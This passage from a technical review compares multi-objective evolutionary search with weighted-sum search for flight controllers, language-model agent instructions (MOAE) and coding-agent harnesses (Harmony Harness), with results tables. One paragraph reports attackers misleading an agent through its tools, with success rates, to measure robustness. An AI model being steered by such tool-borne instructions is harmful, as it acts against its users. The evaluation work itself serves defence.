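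SERL extends a kind of hybrid in which every controller in the population adds its experience to a shared memory. A separate controller learns from this memory by reinforcement learning, and a copy of it periodically replaces the weakest member of the population. The population supplies varied experience, and the separate controller improves its weights much faster than random mutation would.

SERL tracked the desired flight attitude better than a controller trained only by reinforcement learning in nine of ten cases, which included faults and changed flight conditions. Its control signals were also smoother. This is evidence that a population can help make a controller robust, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of separate safety and performance scores.

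SERL also adapts a gentler form of mutation from an earlier hybrid by Bodnar and colleagues. Ordinary random mutation can erase what a network has learned, because a small change to one weight may alter its behaviour completely. The gentler version uses the parent's recorded experience to estimate how strongly each weight affects the outputs, and changes the influential weights less. For example, dividing a planned change of 0.1 by each weight's sensitivity would move a weight with sensitivity 10 by 0.01 and one with sensitivity 0.5 by 0.2.

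Researchers call such changes safe mutations, but "safe" here means only that the offspring behaves much like its parent. If the parent drives too close to walls, its offspring probably will too. Replacing polynomial mutation in NSGA-II with this method might reduce the number of wildly behaving offspring, but the flight study doesn't test that combination.

### Separate scores for language-model agents

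Some 2026 studies of language-model agents directly compare a Pareto front with a weighted sum. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) evolved short written instructions on how an agent should plan, use tools, check its work and decide when to stop, without changing the model itself.

MOAE scores each attempt on three objectives: how many of the task's requirements it meets, how well it uses its tools, and how much untrusted content influences it, which is the safety risk. For each request, the agent makes one initial attempt and then two rounds of three, with each attempt in a round aimed at improving one objective. MOAE keeps every attempt that no other dominates in an archive, which replaces NSGA-II's population. With only seven attempts, MOAE doesn't need crowding distance.

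The weighted-sum baseline also had seven attempts per request and gave each objective a weight of one-third. Another baseline simply ran the original agent seven times. The same rule chose the final answer for every search: discard any attempt with a worse task score or higher risk than the initial one, then prefer good tool use, low risk and a high task score, in that order. These are the task score and safety risk on 180 travel-planning requests:

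| Model | No search | Seven independent attempts | Weighted sum | MOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.493 / 0.533 | 0.557 / 0.369 | 0.546 / 0.391 | 0.585 / 0.400 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.748 / 0.304 | 0.816 / 0.280 | 0.792 / 0.207 | 0.844 / 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.631 / 0.275 | 0.705 / 0.244 | 0.643 / 0.280 | 0.726 / 0.179 |

MOAE had higher task scores than the weighted sum with all three models, but it was clearly safer only with DeepSeek. The weighted sum was also a fairly weak baseline, because seven independent attempts beat it on task score every time.

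Removing the archive from MOAE helps show what the front contributes. With Gemma, the full method improved the task score by 0.096 and reduced risk by 0.096. Without the archive, it improved the score by 0.087 and reduced risk by 0.079. Removing the targeted changes to the instructions had a larger effect, leaving an improvement of 0.044 in the score and a reduction of 0.055 in risk. The archive therefore helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

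The main advantage of NSGA-II was that it let users prioritize either task performance or safety. From the same seven attempts per request, a user of the Gemma agent could select for the task, with a score of 0.871 and a risk of 0.247, or for safety, with a score of 0.650 and a risk of 0.063. A weighted-sum search with half the weight on safety reached a score of 0.742 and a risk of 0.142. Jiang and colleagues tried four sets of weights, which took 28 attempts per request in total.

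Another tested method draws new weights at each step and uses the Chebyshev score. With Gemma, it had a lower task score than MOAE (0.817) but also a lower risk (0.193), so neither dominated the other. In three repeated runs on a separate set of requests, the two methods' differences in task score and risk were generally within the margin of error.

In another set of tests, attackers tried to mislead the agent through its tools. Attacks on the Qwen3 agent succeeded in 6 of 64 cases (9.4 per cent) without a search and in none with MOAE. Zero successes in 64 independent cases is still consistent with a true rate as high as 4.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These tests had no weighted-sum baseline.

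MOAE also differs from controller evolution in that it runs a new search for every request and returns the selected attempt as the answer, while an evolved controller has to work in new episodes.

### Secure code that doesn't work

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich et al., 2026) evolved the harnesses of coding agents using separate scores for functionality (the code passes its tests) and security (a known exploit fails against it).

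Harmony Harness uses MOEA/D instead of NSGA-II. MOEA/D divides the search into several smaller problems, each with its own weights for the two objectives, and keeps the best harness found for each. It compares harnesses by Chebyshev score, which is calculated from how far each objective falls short of the best value found so far.

Suppose the best results so far are 80 per cent working code and 90 per cent secure code. A harness with 70 and 60 per cent falls short by 10 and 30 points. Weights of 0.5 each reduce these shortfalls to 5 and 15, and the harness's score is the larger of the two, so only better security can improve it. A weighted sum would reward an improvement in either objective, so the search could keep improving the easier one.

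Yu and colleagues compared several ways of accepting new harnesses on 30 tasks, with the same starting harness and computing budget. These are average percentages over three runs:

| Search | Working code | Secure code | Both on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Working code only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Hard security limit | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
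| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Searching for security alone increased the number of secure solutions from about 17 to 20 out of 30, but the number that were both secure and working stayed at 14. The additional secure code was for tasks that the agent failed to solve.

Separate averages can hide this problem. If a harness produces working code on a fraction f of tasks and secure code on a fraction s, the fraction with both lies between

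max(0, f + s − 1) and min(f, s)

If 70 per cent of solutions work and 66.7 per cent are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 36.7 to 66.7 per cent. Similarly, a controller that avoids collisions in 80 per cent of episodes and completes the task in 80 per cent may do both in as few as 60 per cent. NSGA-II compares controllers using only the two averages, so a designer should also count the episodes that are both safe and successful.

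The hard limit did little to improve security. Yu and colleagues explain that it counts every harness above the limit as equally safe, so the search doesn't favor the more secure ones.

Harmony Harness beat the weighted-sum version by 6.7 percentage points on the combined measure, or about two tasks out of 30. On security alone, the gap was about six tasks. The two versions shared their other main features, so this comparison tests the rule for accepting new harnesses. In a separate comparison, adding one of those shared features, a planner that chooses a different workflow for each task, raised the combined measure by 10 points.

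The Pareto front was narrow. In a simpler version of the search, one harness was best on both objectives by the last generation, so no trade-off remained on the tasks used for evolution. The gain in security came more from continued selection for both objectives than from a wide choice of harnesses.

The evolved harness improved security over the initial harness by 36.6 points on the tasks used for evolution and by 20 points on new tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-improvement method that Yu and colleagues ran with a single combined reward, gained 20 points on the original tasks and nothing on the new ones. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the combined reward may not explain the smaller gains.

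### Comparisons at equal computing cost

None of these studies compares NSGA-II with a weighted sum or constrained reinforcement learning on the same controller task with the same computing budget. Moshaiov and Zadok give one and two objectives equal budgets but never combine the scores. The two studies of language-model agents include weighted sums at equal budgets, but they use other search algorithms and evolve instructions or programs instead of network weights. Paolo and colleagues include constrained reinforcement learning, but they do not include NSGA-II or give the methods equal computation. None of the studies runs the same controller search with and without a performance floor.

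Whether NSGA-II beats weighted-sum search in a fair comparison could depend on how many trade-offs the designer wants to see. In Flappy Ball, 960,000 episodes would be enough for 500 generations of NSGA-II, one weighted-sum search of the same length, or five weighted-sum searches of 100 generations each. NSGA-II could lose to the single long search and still beat the five short ones.

Evolution is hard to compare with reinforcement learning because equal numbers of simulator steps don't mean equal computation. Evolution only runs each network, whereas reinforcement learning also calculates how to adjust every weight. CARLA is a slow simulator, so the number of steps would matter most there. With a fast simulator, processor time would be a better measure.
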